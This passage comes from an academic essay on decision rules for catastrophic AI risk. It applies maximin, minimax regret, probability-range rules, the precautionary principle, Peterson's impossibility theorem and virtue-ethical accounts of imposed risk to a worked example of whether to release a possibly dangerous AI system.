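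People could hardly accept extinction, but the case for maximin also requires that the worst outcome of waiting be acceptable. A world that holds back AI could still suffer a terrible pandemic that AI would have helped to prevent. If waiting could end as badly as releasing AI, it does not guarantee an acceptable outcome.

The threat also seems realistic enough for Gardiner's purposes. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before people can safely ignore it. A median estimate of 5% for extinction or permanent disempowerment is far from negligible. Still, Sunstein points out that calling a threat unrealistic requires some knowledge of its probability, which people in this situation supposedly lack. Such judgments can also become badly outdated, as Sunstein thinks has happened with Gardiner's application of the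 argument to genetically modified crops and Elster's similar reasoning about nuclear power.

### Verdicts on the release example

In the release example, immediate release and staged release can both end at −10,000, since the tests used in staged release miss 2 in 10 dangerous systems. Holding never ends below 0, so it is the maximin choice at every *p* above zero. Even if *p* were one in a billion, a developer following maximin would have to give up almost the full 100 units of expected benefit.

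Better tests would not change this unless they were perfect. Even if they missed only one dangerous system in a million, the worst outcome of staged release would still be −10,000. In practice, then, the rule requires proof of safety. It also gives a developer no reason to pay for tests that are very good but imperfect, although those tests could have a high expected value.

The verdict also depends on the assumption that holding prevents the harm. If a rival will release the same system when the developer holds, then holding also leads to −10,000 if the system is dangerous. All three options then have the same worst outcome, so maximin does not favor any of them. One refinement breaks such ties by comparing the second-worst outcomes. It favors staged release if the rival would also stop after seeing the tests catch a danger, but not if the rival would continue anyway.

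### Objections under unknown probabilities

Sunstein's 2024 article considers four objections to maximin when probabilities are unknown. He thinks the weakest is that Rawls's conditions make the rule trivial. According to this objection, people should obviously pay $1 to remove an unknown chance of catastrophe, and the hard cases are those where precaution is expensive.

For these cases Sunstein proposes asking how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives and how much people lose by avoiding it. Rough answers may be possible even when nobody knows the probabilities. Suppose a technology could bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or a net loss of $10 million. Maximin favors a ban, but Sunstein would consider allowing the technology because the possible loss is small compared with the possible gain. In the release example, by contrast, holding gives up at most 100 units and avoids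 a possible loss of 10,000, so maximin looks reasonable if *p* really is unknown.

Economists often object that maximin makes sense only for someone infinitely risk-averse, who would sacrifice any gain to avoid the slightest chance of the worst outcome. Sunstein replies that this assumes people know the chance is slight. But he concedes that the objection can work when they know the probability lies within a low range, such as 0.02% to 0.05%. In the release example, immediate release has the highest expected value throughout that range, yet maximin still favors holding.

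Other economists, including Milton Friedman, denied that unknown probabilities exist, arguing that people's choices reveal the probabilities they act on. Sunstein answers that his two Labrador retrievers also make choices about cars and strange noises. An observer could infer probabilities from their behavior, but that would not show that the dogs know the odds. A defender of expected value can fairly reply that people have to act anyway and should at least act consistently, which is a good reason to settle on a number but does not make it accurate.

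Sunstein takes most seriously the objection that completely unknown probabilities are rare. Regulators can often say at least that a risk is between 1% and 5%, and sometimes a range is enough. If *p* is anywhere between 0.5% and 4%, staged release has the highest expected value, so the developer doesn't need a more precise estimate. Sunstein agrees that completely unknown probabilities are rare, but thinks people face some of them now.

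Maximin also works badly when a society must divide limited money among many dangers. Sunstein imagines a society facing 20 potentially catastrophic hazards of unknown probability and 20 others that would be extremely bad, some with a 90% chance of happening. If the society followed maximin, it could spend everything on the first catastrophic hazard and have nothing left for a disaster that is almost certain.

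The economist John Harsanyi preferred to treat possibilities as equally likely when nothing favors one over another. Sunstein calls this arbitrary, because a lack of information is no evidence that the chances are equal. Even with Harsanyi's approach, holding is still the best option in the release example, because setting *p* at 50% gives staged release an expected value of −955.

In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) called the rule a "terrible idea" for regulation in general, but made exceptions for some very bad worst cases and for unknown probabilities. He also warned that eliminating dangers can eliminate "miracles," which are unlikely but enormous benefits. In 2024 he left more room for precaution, concluding that strong protective measures are reasonable when catastrophe is a real possibility, its probability is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, even if some of the measures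 later prove unnecessary.

### Minimax regret

Maximin ignores what people give up by playing safe, while minimax regret accounts for it. An option's regret in a given state is how much less valuable it is than the best option in that state. The decision-maker picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. According to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), people sometimes confuse this rule with maximin, although the two agree only in special cases.

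The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson in which maximin and minimax regret lead to different choices. A lake seems to be dying, and adding iron acetate might save it, might be unnecessary or might fail. The death of the lake is worth −12, and the chemical's effect on animals that drink the water is worth −5. The worst outcome is −17 if the chemical is added and −12 if nothing is done, so maximin favors doing nothing. But the largest regret is 5 for adding the chemical and 7 for doing nothing, so minimax regret favors adding it. Hansson considers doing nothing the precautionary choice because it avoids the worst outcome. Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to lost benefits.

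The release example has these regrets:

| Option | Safe system | Dangerous, tests would catch it | Dangerous, tests would miss it | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Staged release | 10 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Hold | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Minimax regret also favors holding, because it ignores how rarely the tests miss. Minimax regret does better than maximin when a rival would release the system if the developer held. If that rival would stop after a failed test, staged release has a largest regret of 10, compared with 10,000 for the other two options.

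### Rules for a range of probabilities

People who cannot name a single probability can often name a range. They can then calculate each option's expected value at every probability in the range and pick the option whose lowest expected value is highest. This keeps maximin's pessimism but applies it to the probability instead of the outcome. In the release example, the lowest expected values are:

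| Option | *p* between 0.1% and 3% | *p* between 0.1% and 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | −203 | −910 |
| Staged release | 27.3 | −119 |
| Hold | 0 | 0 |

The rule favors staged release for the narrower range and holding for the wider one. Here it amounts to treating the top of the range as the true probability, and it switches from staged release to holding once the top passes about 4.3%. The rule now gives some weight to imperfect tests. But a developer could reverse the decision by including or excluding one alarmed expert, and the rule favors holding for the range of 0% to 70% in the 2023 survey of AI researchers.

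Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, describes an experiment that shows why such rules appeal to people. One urn contains equal numbers of red and blue balls, and another contains both colors in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever color they are assigned. No single probability for the second urn can explain this, because if red has less than a 50% chance there, blue must have more. Farber thinks this attitude may be irrational in a laboratory but more reasonable elsewhere. If two models of a situation give completely different predictions, people probably do not understand the situation, and both models could be wrong.

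Farber calls maximin a "blunt tool" when precaution is expensive, and sees advantages in taking a weighted average of each option's lowest and highest expected values. The weight on the lowest value expresses how pessimistic the decision-maker is. For a range of 0.1% to 10%, staged release beats holding if that weight is below about 42%. The method doesn't determine the right weight, but officials who use it have to state their pessimism openly, so others can challenge it.

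Minimax regret can also be applied to expected values over a range of probabilities. Suppose *p* lies between 0.1% and 6%. Staged release could do up to about 35 units worse than holding, while holding could do up to about 90 units worse than immediate release. Minimax regret therefore selects staged release, although the lowest-expected-value rule selects holding. The two rules give the same answer again once the top of the range passes about 8.6%.

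Another approach, which Farber credits to researchers at the RAND Corporation, is to look for a plan that performs reasonably well under many assumptions. Analysts run computer models with hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions, find the conditions in which a plan fails, revise the plan and run the models again. For a staged release, they could vary their assumptions about the danger, the quality of the tests and the behavior of rivals, then add stopping points where the plan fails. The results would still depend on which possibilities the analysts thought to include.

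### When the list of possibilities is incomplete

Standard decision theory starts from a complete list of possible states, which can be unrealistic. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) discusses an example, a study by the economists Cogley and Sargent that treats the US Federal Reserve as choosing among three theories of the economy from 1960 onward, although economists had not yet developed two of them.

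In the standard theory, a state is either possible or impossible. Dominitz and Manski instead give each state a degree of membership, from 0 to 1, in the set of possible states. Unlike probabilities, these degrees need not add up to 1, so a developer can take a new danger more seriously without taking any other possibility less seriously. A "residual state" stands for whatever nobody has thought of.

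Dominitz and Manski multiply the value or regret in each state by the state's degree of membership. They then check whether the weighted rules meet three requirements:

- An option that is never worse than another, and sometimes better, must rank at least as high.
- States with a membership of zero must not affect the choice.
- If a rule picks an option that would be best in a certain state, raising that state's membership must not make it pick one that would be worse there.

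Weighted minimax regret and the weighted sum of values, which resembles expected value, meet all three. Weighted maximin often violates the second or third. Suppose a cautious plan is worth 80 if some danger is real and 60 if it is not, while a bold plan is worth 70 and 100. With a membership of 0.5 for the danger and 1 for its absence, the lowest weighted values are 40 for the cautious plan and 35 for the bold one, so the rule picks the cautious plan. Raising the danger's membership to 1 changes these values to 60 and 70, so the rule switches to the bold plan even though the danger now has more weight.

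Regret avoids this problem because the best option in each state has zero regret. In the release example, suppose the memberships are 1 for a safe system, 0.02 for a danger that tests would catch and 0.005 for a danger they would miss. The largest weighted regrets are then 200 for immediate release, 50 for staged release and 100 for holding. Weighted minimax regret therefore favors staged release, whereas the unweighted version favored holding.

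The residual state needs some structure before it can affect a decision. Dominitz and Manski suggest setting limits on how much worse one option could be than another if something unforeseen happens. Suppose the developer is choosing between staged release and holding, and gives the residual state a membership of 0.01. If an unforeseen problem could make staged release 10,000 units worse than holding, staged release has a weighted regret of 100. Holding's largest regret is 90, the benefit of staged release if the system is safe, so minimax regret now favors holding. If the unforeseen problem could make staged release at most 5,000 units worse, minimax regret still favors staged release.

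This gives precaution a more precise basis than a general fear of the unknown, but the developer must still judge how bad a surprise could be. Dominitz and Manski admit that people may find it hard to assign a membership to a state they cannot describe, and they plan to study whether real decision-makers find the idea useful. The argument also works only if surprises are likely to be worse for the riskier option. That is plausible for a system with untested abilities. However, the system's unforeseen effects could include benefits, and a developer who holds back can be surprised too.

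## The precautionary principle and the burden of proof

### Harm, evidence and response

Officials who apply a treaty or a safety law rarely have a complete list of their options and the possible outcomes. They need to know how serious a threat must be before they act, how much evidence is enough and what they should then do. Each version of the precautionary principle is a set of answers to these questions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Alan Randall's general form, which has a threshold for each question. If there is evidence stronger than E of a threat more serious than T, people should use a remedy stronger than R.

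Changing any of these settings can change the advice. The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, contrasts two versions. One bans any activity that might cause irreversible harm. The other requires a switch to a feasible alternative once there is some scientific evidence of harm. The ban would stop almost every advanced AI model, since someone can always describe a way it might cause such harm. The milder version would allow a model until tests or incidents pointed to a danger, and might then require only a switch to a weaker one.

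Weak versions, such as Rio's, hold only that a lack of proof is no excuse for inaction. Sunstein has called this trivial because everyone already accepts it. But some people do want to wait before regulating AI. The legal scholar John McGinnis, quoted in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025), would postpone regulation aimed at existential risk until regulators know more. Steel adds that even a weak version limits how governments can decide. It rules out always requiring a cost-benefit analysis to show that a precaution's expected benefits exceed its expected costs, because officials could then never act against a danger whose probability nobody knew.

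Steel also argues from history, comparing cases in which governments acted too late with cases that critics call excessive precaution. Late action often led to serious and lasting harm, while the supposedly excessive measures were mostly mild and easy to reverse, such as a US warning label on products containing saccharin. The comparison may understate the harm from caution, since people who die because a treatment was never developed rarely appear in such records.

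### Who has to prove what

Strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid an activity until its proponents have shown that it is safe. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026), which questions whether general intelligence helps a species survive, applies the principle to artificial general intelligence as a guide to who bears the burden of proof, not as a ban. Developers would have to show that the risks are manageable, rather than critics having to show that they are not.

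The standard of proof matters as much as the burden. Suppose a regulator lets the developer in the release example proceed only after showing that the chance of catastrophe is below 1%. The developer must then show that *p* is below 1% to release immediately, but only that *p* is below 5% to release in stages, because the tests catch four out of five dangerous systems. If the regulator insisted on a chance of zero, only perfect tests would be enough, and the rule would lead to the same choice as maximin.

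The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is poor. If people know only that *p* lies between 0.1% and 10%, staged release has a chance of catastrophe between 0.02% and 2%. Neither the developer nor a critic can show whether that chance is above or below 1%. The system is therefore released if critics bear the burden and withheld if the developer does.

The burden of proof also affects how much anyone learns about a product's safety. A company that must demonstrate safety has a reason to run tests, while a company whose product counts as safe until proven otherwise may prefer not to test it. Safety cases place the burden on developers by having them argue from evidence that a system is safe. Regulators can also split the burden by asking critics for some evidence of serious harm and developers for information about the product.

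Some philosophers apply precaution to how evidence is judged. In ordinary science, reporting an effect that does not exist is usually worse than missing a real one for a while, but a safety regulator has reason to prefer false alarms to missed dangers, up to a point. Suppose that in the release example, with *p* at 1%, stricter tests would catch 90% of dangerous systems instead of 80% but would also block some safe ones. They would raise the expected value of staged release as long as they blocked fewer than about 11% of safe systems.

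Irreversible harm can justify waiting even for people who are not averse to risk. If they can learn more by waiting, an option that keeps other choices open has extra value, which economists call option value. The release example leaves this out because it sets the value of holding at 0. Suppose a year of research would show for certain whether the system is safe, but the delay would lower the benefit from 100 to 80. When *p* is 5%, waiting a year is worth 0.95 × 80 = 76, compared with −14.5 for staged release. But inaction can also have irreversible effects. If countries delay cutting emissions, the extra greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a century or more.

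### The objection that it forbids every option

In *Precautions & nature*, Sunstein calls the strongest forms of the precautionary principle incoherent. If people must avoid every step that might cause serious harm, they must not release a powerful AI system, because it might be dangerous. But they must not hold it back either, because some people might die of diseases it would have helped to cure.

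Randall replies that most versions of the principle apply only to severe threats, and that the dangers of acting and not acting are seldom equal. Steel thinks a minimum standard of evidence does not prevent the contradiction when the harms of the precaution also meet that standard.

Sandin, who also reads precaution as a virtue, suggests considering only the danger that is salient in the context. On this view, a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics before an operation is taking a precaution against infection, and the spread of resistant bacteria is a separate matter. Steel sees no justification for ignoring a plausible and significant side effect. Other defenders of precaution say the duty not to cause harm is stronger than the duty to do good. But a government that imposes a regulation is acting too, so the stronger duty also covers the harms of the regulation.

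### Steel's account

Steel's answer is proportionality, the idea that a precaution should match the plausibility and severity of the threat. He divides it into two requirements:

- **Consistency:** The version of the principle that supports a precaution must not also count against it.
- **Efficiency:** Among the precautions that pass this test, people should prefer the less costly ones.

Steel combines these with a procedural rule, the Meta-Precautionary Principle, under which uncertainty should not be a reason for failing to act against serious threats. Officials therefore must not put off a decision indefinitely while they compare costs.

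Manson's review of *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* describes how Steel applies the principle to climate change. Steel counts climate change as potentially catastrophic because it could severely harm many millions of people. He does not consider it a catastrophe that an effective carbon tax would lower world output by an estimated 1% to 3.5% by 2050. A version of the principle aimed at catastrophes can therefore support the tax without also opposing it.

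To choose a version of the precautionary principle, officials first set a safety target and treat any failure to meet it as the harm. They then adopt the lowest standard of evidence that still gives consistent advice. Steel states these standards in words, such as "some scientific evidence," but numbers make the method easier to follow.

Suppose *p* is 1% in the release example, and holding the system back leaves a 0.3% chance of an equally terrible pandemic that the system would have prevented. The chance of catastrophe is then 1% with immediate release, about 0.2% with staged release and 0.3% with holding the system back.

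| Reject options with a chance of catastrophe above | Options that remain |
|---|---|
| 0% | None |
| 0.1% | None |
| 0.25% | Staged release |
| 0.5% | Staged release and holding |
| 2% | All three |

The two lowest limits rule out every option, which is the contradiction Sunstein describes. The lowest limit in the table that allows any option is 0.25%, and it selects staged release.

If holding had only a 0.05% chance of catastrophe, a limit of 0.1% would already give consistent advice, and the developer would have to hold, even though staged release would have an expected value about 74 units higher. With limits this fine, the method amounts to picking the option with the lowest chance of catastrophe and using benefits only to break ties. Cruder standards let benefits count for more. An official who could only tell whether a chance was above or below 0.5% would treat staged release and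 holding alike, and efficiency would then favor staged release.

The choice of safety target matters just as much. If the target were to avoid a thousand preventable deaths rather than a global catastrophe, withholding a medically useful system might guarantee missing it. Manson objects that Steel does not explain what makes an outcome catastrophic, or how to compare a health catastrophe with an economic one.

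Manson also worries that Steel's approach counts the same harm two or three times. Scientists using precautionary methods would be more likely to report a danger, governments would tell regulators to favor precaution, and the regulators would then judge the report by a precautionary rule.

### A legal duty to regulate AI

Druzin and colleagues argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. Many experts warn of this risk, and extinction would be serious and irreversible. The experts disagree about how likely extinction is, but under the Rio wording a lack of certainty is no reason to delay. Small island states made a similar argument about climate change in 1991, when Vanuatu's ambassador said, "The proof, we fear, will kill us."

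The Rio Declaration concerns the environment, so the argument depends on extending the principle to other dangers. To support this extension, Druzin and colleagues cite treaties on chemicals and biotechnology and trade rules on food safety. The extension is disputable, however. A World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognized precaution as a general principle of international law, and some scholars think it applies only to the environment.

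It is also unclear whether the principle requires states to act or only permits them to. Permission would help a state defend restrictions on AI against trade complaints, while a duty would put a state that did nothing in breach of the law. To support a duty, Druzin and colleagues cite a 2011 opinion from the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. The chamber treated precaution as part of a state's duty of due diligence, which applies once there are "plausible indications of potential risks." They also rely on the right to life in human rights treaties, partly because international courts can already hear human rights complaints.

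Druzin and colleagues would place the burden of proof on AI developers, because developers should understand their systems before selling them and hold much of the relevant information. But they concede that reversing the burden does not yet have enough international support. The International Court of Justice declined to infer such a reversal in a 2010 case.

They distinguish cost-benefit analysis from cost-effectiveness, which means reaching a chosen level of protection as cheaply as possible. The Rio wording requires only cost-effectiveness. They also draw support from Sunstein, whose "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" allows a large margin of safety against potential catastrophes of unknown probability.

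Even if all of this is correct, it does little to settle how fast AI development should proceed. A state might fulfill a duty of diligence by requiring tests and sharing information with other states, without delaying any release. The right to life can also be a reason to use AI. In its recommendation on AI ethics, UNESCO encourages states to use AI to improve health and protect that right, so a state that blocked a medically valuable system would have to explain how blocking it protected life.

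### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute organized a much more specific public statement. According to the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until developing it has "strong public buy-in."

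Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon among the statement's supporters. The Future of Life Institute has counted more than 71,000 signatures. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports the organizers' own polling, in which 64% agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo.

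This standard of proof is unusually high. A company could not lift the ban by showing that its system was safe, because scientists in general would have to agree. Such agreement seems a long way off, since AI researchers' estimates of extinction risk differ so widely. Public buy-in is a separate condition that concerns consent, so people could refuse a system even if every scientist considered it safe. Häggström's demand for majority support would give them the same power.

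The ban would also apply before there was a finished system to test. If Bostrom is right that researchers make the fastest progress on safety once they can study a very capable system, scientists might struggle to reach a consensus without such a system. Supporters of the statement can answer that a system may already be beyond human control by the time it fails a test.

The organizers want people to keep using AI tools to solve pressing problems, which makes the proposal easier to defend on Steel's terms. The more of AI's medical benefits people can get without superintelligence, the weaker the objection that the ban itself would be catastrophic.

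### Peterson's impossibility result

A precautionary rule can give consistent advice in one case and still conflict with other principles of rational choice. In 2006, the philosopher Martin Peterson argued that every reasonable version of the precautionary principle has this problem. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) sets out his argument and criticizes it.

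Peterson divides outcomes into fatal and nonfatal ones, where "fatal" simply means bad enough to call for precaution. People need not know exact probabilities, but they must be able to judge which outcomes are more likely. Peterson's main theorem concerns four conditions:

- **Precaution:** If two options could lead to equally bad fatal outcomes and neither chance is negligible, people should prefer the safer option when the other is sufficiently more likely to be fatal.
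- **Trade-offs:** If a nonfatal outcome becomes more likely at the expense of a better one, some real reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for it.
- **Dominance:** People should not prefer one option to another that is at least as good in every possible state.
- **Ordering:** People can rank all their options without going in circles.

Peterson proved that nobody can satisfy all four, and concluded that precaution has to go. The main conflict is between precaution and trade-offs. Consider two plans for releasing an AI system, with numbers invented for illustration:

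| Plan | Large benefit (100) | Modest benefit (50) | Catastrophe (−10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 60% | 39.7% | 0.3% |
| Careful | 19.8% | 80.1% | 0.1% |

Both plans have an expected value of 49.85, so someone who trades off outcomes in this way must consider them equally good. But the bold plan is three times as likely to end in catastrophe. If that difference is large enough for the precaution condition to apply, the same person must strictly prefer the careful plan.

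### Boyer-Kassem's reply

Boyer-Kassem rejects several of Peterson's assumptions. The theorem requires a list of possible outcomes, but many writers think precaution matters most when nobody can provide one. Before scientists discovered that certain refrigerants and propellants were destroying the ozone layer, a decision-maker could not have listed that outcome. The theorem would therefore not apply to some of the most important cases.

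Boyer-Kassem also objects to the condition about trade-offs. Supporters of precaution, as Peterson himself describes them, think some outcomes are so bad that people should avoid them even if that means giving up enormous benefits. The condition is based on the opposite view, so its conflict with precaution is unsurprising. More generally, Boyer-Kassem doubts that people can always weigh very different values against each other, such as economic gains in one place and human lives in another.

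The last objection is that Peterson's precaution condition compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each option. Boyer-Kassem imagines a leak at a nuclear power plant that a repair team could fix in two ways. One method would kill the team in a single scenario with a probability of 10%, and the other in any of five scenarios, each with a probability of 4%. Peterson's condition favors the second method because 4% is less than 10%, even though that method's total risk is 20%. Describing the five scenarios as one would reverse the advice, so even supporters of precaution should reject the condition.

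Peterson replied that a similar theorem should be possible for values that people cannot compare. Boyer-Kassem doubted this and stood by the original objections in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017).

### Extending the result to deep uncertainty

Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, proves versions of Peterson's theorems under far weaker assumptions. Stewart assumes only that people can say which of the available options are acceptable, not that they can rank all their options or compare the likelihood of every pair of events. Someone can find two options acceptable without being able to say which is better, or whether they are equally good.

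One theorem concerns a rule that makes an option unacceptable if it is more likely than another to end in catastrophe, and makes two options acceptable if they are equally likely to do so. Suppose two release plans each have a 1% chance of catastrophe. Plan A has a 0.8% chance of a million deaths and a 0.2% chance of extinction, while plan B has a 0.2% chance of a million deaths and a 0.8% chance of extinction.

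Both plans are acceptable under the rule. But Stewart also assumes that, other things being equal, only the plan with the better chance of the less terrible outcome is acceptable. Only plan A is then acceptable, and this contradicts the rule. The proof uses only the part of the rule about equal chances, so a defender of precaution can drop that part and choose between the plans by severity.

The other theorem extends Peterson's main result. Stewart's precaution condition makes an option unacceptable if it is sufficiently more likely than the alternative to cause a comparable catastrophe. The condition covers only options with a single catastrophic outcome and counts every scenario that leads to it. Splitting one danger into five scenarios therefore makes no difference, which resolves the leaking power plant example.

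Stewart replaces Peterson's demand for exact trade-offs with the much weaker claim that, in at least one pair of options with the same possible outcomes, the option that is sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe is still acceptable. The bold and careful plans could be such a pair. This claim directly contradicts the precaution condition, which rules out the riskier option in every such pair.

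The proof answers the complaint that Peterson assumed people can compare all values, and Steel's objection that people have no principled way to find a trade-off that balances exactly. But it does not show that anyone should accept the bold plan. Someone who thinks no benefit could justify a noticeably higher chance of catastrophe can consistently reject that plan and every similar one.

Stewart's reply about unknown outcomes is less complete. He allows the list of outcomes to be vague and provisional, but doubts that precaution can guide anyone who has no list at all. A developer can list "some unforeseen failure", but still needs to judge whether it is more likely under one plan than another before the theorem applies.

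### Versions that survive

The theorems do not affect weak versions of the principle, such as the one in the Rio Declaration, because those versions do not rank options. The theorems rule out a strong version that requires always rejecting the option noticeably more likely to be catastrophic, but also sometimes allows that option's benefits to outweigh the extra danger.

A strong version can survive if its supporters give up such trade-offs. Stewart describes an approach by Bartha and several co-authors in which people first avoid catastrophe and only then maximize expected utility. In the original release example, this approach, like maximin, favors holding whenever *p* is above zero. If holding instead has a 0.3% chance of catastrophe and *p* is 1%, the approach favors staged release. Fixed limits like those used above to illustrate Steel's account also restrict trade-offs. With a limit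 of 0.2%, the careful plan passes and the bold plan fails, however large its benefits.

Stewart explores the reverse order. People first keep every option that has the highest expected utility for at least one probability in their range. From those, they choose the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. In the release example, this leads to the same choice as the lowest-expected-value rule.

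The two rules can disagree when an option is safe but never best. Suppose a government can fund a defense against AI-assisted cyberattacks, a defense against AI-designed diseases, or a general program. Exactly one of the dangers is real, and the chance that it is cyberattacks is between 20% and 80%. Each specialized defense is worth 100 against its own danger and 0 against the other, while the general program is worth 40 either way.

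The lowest-expected-value rule selects the general program, because it guarantees 40, while the expected value of each special defense could be as low as 20. But at every probability in the range, one of the special defenses has an expected value of at least 50. Stewart's rule uses caution only to choose among options that have the highest expected value at some probability in the range, so it rejects the general program.

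## How virtue ethics judges a decision to impose risk

### Judging the decision, not the result

The philosophers Athanassoulis and Ross (2010), in *A Virtue Ethical Account of Making Decisions about Risk*, start with who is taking a risk, why they are taking it, and who would suffer if it went wrong. People can apply expected value, maximin or a precautionary rule without knowing any of this, though they do need to know what each option could lead to.

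Virtue ethicists judge a decision to take a risk by whether it was reasonable when the person made it. One of their examples is a gambler who bets half her salary on the horses instead of paying for her children's food and heating. The bet is irresponsible even if the horse wins and the family becomes rich. By the same reasoning, a developer who released a dangerous system without testing it, and by luck caused no harm, would deserve as much blame as one whose system caused a disaster.

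Athanassoulis and Ross present this as a break with consequentialism, the view that an act's consequences determine whether it is right, but it breaks with only one version, which the encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* calls actualism. Actualism judges an act by its actual outcome. If an engineer does not reinforce a bridge that has a 50% chance of collapsing under a heavy load, and the bridge holds, actualism implies that the engineer acted rightly. Nobody can use actualism to make a decision, because the outcome is still unknown. People who maximize expected value also judge a decision by what could be known beforehand, and would also condemn the gambler's bet. Virtue ethicists disagree with them about what makes a decision reasonable.

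The account covers only risks that people choose to take, such as building on a flood plain. Athanassoulis and Ross also assume that the person can estimate, at least roughly, how likely each outcome is. This assumption is hard to apply to AI, where experts' estimates of the danger range from almost nothing to 70%. Read strictly, the definition would exclude a developer who has no idea of the odds. But it would be strange to excuse the developer for that reason, and the rest of the account does not require it. Going ahead in ignorance is also a choice, and people can judge whether it was reasonable.

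### Aristotle's mean

Aristotle defined virtue of character as a disposition to choose the mean between excess and deficiency, as a person of practical wisdom would determine it. Courage, for example, concerns fear. A coward feels too much fear for the situation, and a rash person feels too little.

The same act can therefore be right in one situation and wrong in another. In Athanassoulis and Ross's example, facing a lion is rash if you enter its enclosure at a zoo to impress your friends, but courageous if you stand your ground while your children escape.

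The mean in virtue ethics is not a medium amount of risk, so staged release is not virtuous just because it lies between immediate release and holding a system back. A timid developer might stage the release of a plainly harmless system, and a rash one might stage the release of a system that should never be released. Humility, courage and prudence each require something more specific of a developer than choosing the middle option.

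### Who decides, who benefits and who bears the harm

Athanassoulis and Ross distinguish three roles: the decision maker, who has the information and makes the choice; the harm bearer, who will suffer if things go wrong; and the potential beneficiary, who stands to gain. A solo mountaineer occupies all three roles, and other people usually defer to the mountaineer's judgment. Cases are most troubling when one person decides and stands to benefit while someone else bears the risk.

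When a company releases a powerful AI system, its leaders make the decision, its owners and customers stand to benefit, and everyone may bear the harm. These roles overlap to some extent. Patients may benefit from the system without owning shares in the company, and its leaders would die in an extinction like everyone else. But the other people put at risk can still object, just as bus passengers can object when their driver speeds toward a cliff edge, even though the driver is in danger too.

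It can also be hard to identify who would be harmed. A surgeon knows which patient is at risk, while a company that sells a faulty product may know only that the fault will affect 1% of buyers. Some risks, such as those from smoking near other people, are negligible on any one occasion but build up through repetition. Others fall on future generations. AI could involve all these complications, because a developer may release many models and extinction would also prevent future generations from existing.

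### The lorry driver and the Russian roulette player

Athanassoulis and Ross use two well-known examples to explain when people are to blame for endangering others. In the first, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a man carefully driving a well-maintained lorry kills a child who runs into the road. The driver will feel terrible regret, but he is not morally responsible for the death. In the second, from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, someone plays Russian roulette on a victim who knows nothing about it. The player is to blame even if the gun does not fire.

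Both people knowingly expose someone else to a risk of death. The severity of the possible harm therefore cannot explain the difference, and neither can the mere fact that they knew about it. Athanassoulis and Ross identify three factors that can:

| Factor | Careful lorry driver | Russian roulette player |
|---|---|---|
| Whether those at risk share in the decision | People know that roads are dangerous and arrange their lives around driving | The victim knows nothing and has no say |
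| How good the reasons are | Transport is indispensable to how people live | The player wants excitement |
| How burdens and benefits are spread | Nearly everyone benefits, and the child could have been the driver's own | The player gets the thrill and the victim bears all the danger |

Ross and Athanassoulis, in *The Social Nature of Engineering and Its Implications for Risk Taking*, add that society treats driving as a routine risk. They also point out that driving endangers far more people than a single game of Russian roulette does, so comparing the two by the number of people at risk would wrongly rank driving as worse.

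Critics of AI companies often compare them to the Russian roulette player. In February 2026, the computer scientist Stuart Russell objected to governments letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" (Fortune, 2026). In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) describes the resignation that September of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher formerly at OpenAI, who accused both companies of "gambling with our lives." Bostrom, by contrast, compared launching superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who is already dying.

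None of these comparisons fits closely. According to NDTV's *AI Arms Race Is 'Russian Roulette With Humanity,' Warns Top Researcher*, Russell said that the heads of the biggest AI companies understand the dangers. That matters, but the lorry driver also understands the dangers of driving. Unlike the roulette player, AI companies can point to serious reasons for taking the risk, including cures for diseases. But most people at risk have not agreed to it, as Bostrom's patient has. Many have heard warnings about AI and use it anyway, but using a chatbot is hardly consent to a risk of extinction.

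The lorry driver's defense also depends on having followed rules, such as speed limits, that society accepts. A developer that writes its own safety rules cannot defend itself as easily by showing that it followed them.

### Good and bad reasons

Athanassoulis and Ross object that weighing outcomes by their probability ignores where the values of those outcomes come from. If a Russian roulette player longs for the excitement of almost killing someone, playing may be rational given that desire, but the desire is cruel. This is a good objection to measuring value by whatever the decision maker wants, but it is weaker against an expected-value calculation that gives the victim's life its full weight.

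The same reply applies to the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a rear collision. According to Ross and Athanassoulis, Ford estimated that a redesign would cost $137 million and that compensating victims would cost $49.5 million, and decided against the redesign. They blame this on treating human lives as another financial item. A defender of expected value could say that Ford did the calculation badly, because it counted what deaths would cost the company but left out the harm to the people who died. Still, a company can easily make this mistake, and someone who examined Ford's reasons would notice it at once.

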